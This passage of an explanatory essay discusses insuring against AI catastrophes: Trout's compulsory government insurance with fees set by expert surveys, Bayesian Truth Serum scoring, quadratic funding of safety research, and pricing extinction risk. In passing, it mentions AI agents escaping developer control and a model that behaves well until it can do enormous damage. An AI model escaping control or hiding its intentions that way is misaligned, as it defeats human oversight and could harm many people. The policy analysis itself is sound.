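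Profits are weak evidence that the prices were right, however. An insurer that charges too little for a one-in-a-thousand-year disaster will probably make money for decades. Trout argues more convincingly that it isn't clear whether markets or governments would do better, since neither foresaw the attacks or the lockdowns. Researchers have already described many ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which should help insurers, but they may well have missed some.

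### The state as insurer of last resort

Private insurers can't cover a trillion-dollar accident at any price. In 2024 Trout proposed that the government insure against such accidents, through a compulsory program for anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The developer would pay a fee for each training run based on its expected harm, so cutting the chance of a disaster by 90% would cut the fee for that risk by 90%.

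A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. Nobody can check these answers against the facts, so Trout would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

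Suppose 30% of experts say that a disaster is likely, but their average prediction was that only 15% would. The answer is twice as common as predicted, so those who gave it earn a bonus. The reasoning is that people who hold a view tend to think it more common than other people do, so someone who thinks the disaster is likely should expect others to underestimate how many agree. Answering honestly therefore gives them the best chance of a bonus. This works only if people expect most of the others to answer honestly too.

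Developers would still want to report low risks to reduce their fees. Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own estimate when calculating what it owes, having independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and heavily fining any collusion. The method also depends on people using what they privately know to predict the answers, so Trout would bar participants from running their own surveys just before the official one. But researchers already publish large surveys on the risks of AI, which participants could look up.

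The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the government would add more to those with many contributors. Under the formula Trout has in mind, a project's total funding equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would get $4 million if one company gave $4 million, but $16 million if four companies gave $1 million each. This favors research that helps the whole industry, which each company would otherwise leave its rivals to fund.

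The pricing shares a weakness that Trout criticized in the old federal nuclear guarantee, which charged plants by their power output. His sample survey question asks how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based on that answer would charge careful and careless developers the same for runs of the same size. Trout mentions individual fees, but those would require experts to judge each company's safeguards, and most experts outside a company know little about them. He wrote in his 2025 article that a public compensation fund financed by a fixed charge, such as the per-barrel tax for the American oil spill fund, pays victims but gives companies no reason to be careful.

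### A price on extinction

An insurer has no financial reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim. It also has little reason to care about very large accidents short of extinction. An insurer that has sold a $20 billion policy loses $20 billion whether the accident costs $20 billion or $20 trillion, so its losses are capped, much like those of a judgment-proof developer.

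Trout answers that the dangers overlap, so preventing insurable catastrophes should also make extinction less likely. This is plausible for AI agents that escape their developer's control, since better containment would help against both small and large escapes. It is much less reassuring about a model that behaves well until it can do enormous damage, a case that Weil's near-miss awards can't address either.

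The government couldn't compensate anyone for extinction either, as Trout acknowledges, but it could still charge for the risk. The fee would then be a tax equal to the expected harm. By Weil's figures, the tax on a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would be $80 billion. The tax has an advantage over near-miss awards because the developer pays it before training, whether or not a small accident has happened.

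The fee for a training run with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe would be $80 trillion, which no company could pay. A court can't collect that much after an accident, but requiring the fee in advance would stop the run from starting. The fee would in effect be a ban, and officials would have to decide whether they trusted the experts' risk estimate enough to enforce it.
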